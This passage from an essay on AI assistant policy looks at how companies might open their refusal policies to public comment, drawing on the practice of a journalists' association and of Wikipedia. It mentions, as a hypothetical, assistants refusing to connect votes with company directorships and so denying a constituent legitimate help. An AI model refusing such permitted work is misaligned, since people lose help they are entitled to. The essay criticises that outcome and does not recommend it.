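The journalists' association offers one model. Its ethics committee surveyed more than 700 people, held public discussions and released a draft code two months before the vote, according to SPJ Colorado. That gave outsiders a chance to read the draft and object before the code took effect. Wikipedia's editors discuss disputed biographies on a public noticeboard. Neither group represents the public, and the association has nearly 5,000 members, according to CJR. An AI company could also publish drafts of its worked examples for comment and give people like Lind a way to challenge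 them.

Even a fair process for setting policies wouldn't settle how similar different companies' policies should be. If every major assistant refused to connect votes with company directorships, a constituent couldn't get that help from any of them. If policies differed, a reporter or a stalker who was refused by one assistant could try another. It would make sense for companies to agree on the few refusals that protect people's physical safety and to differ on the rest.
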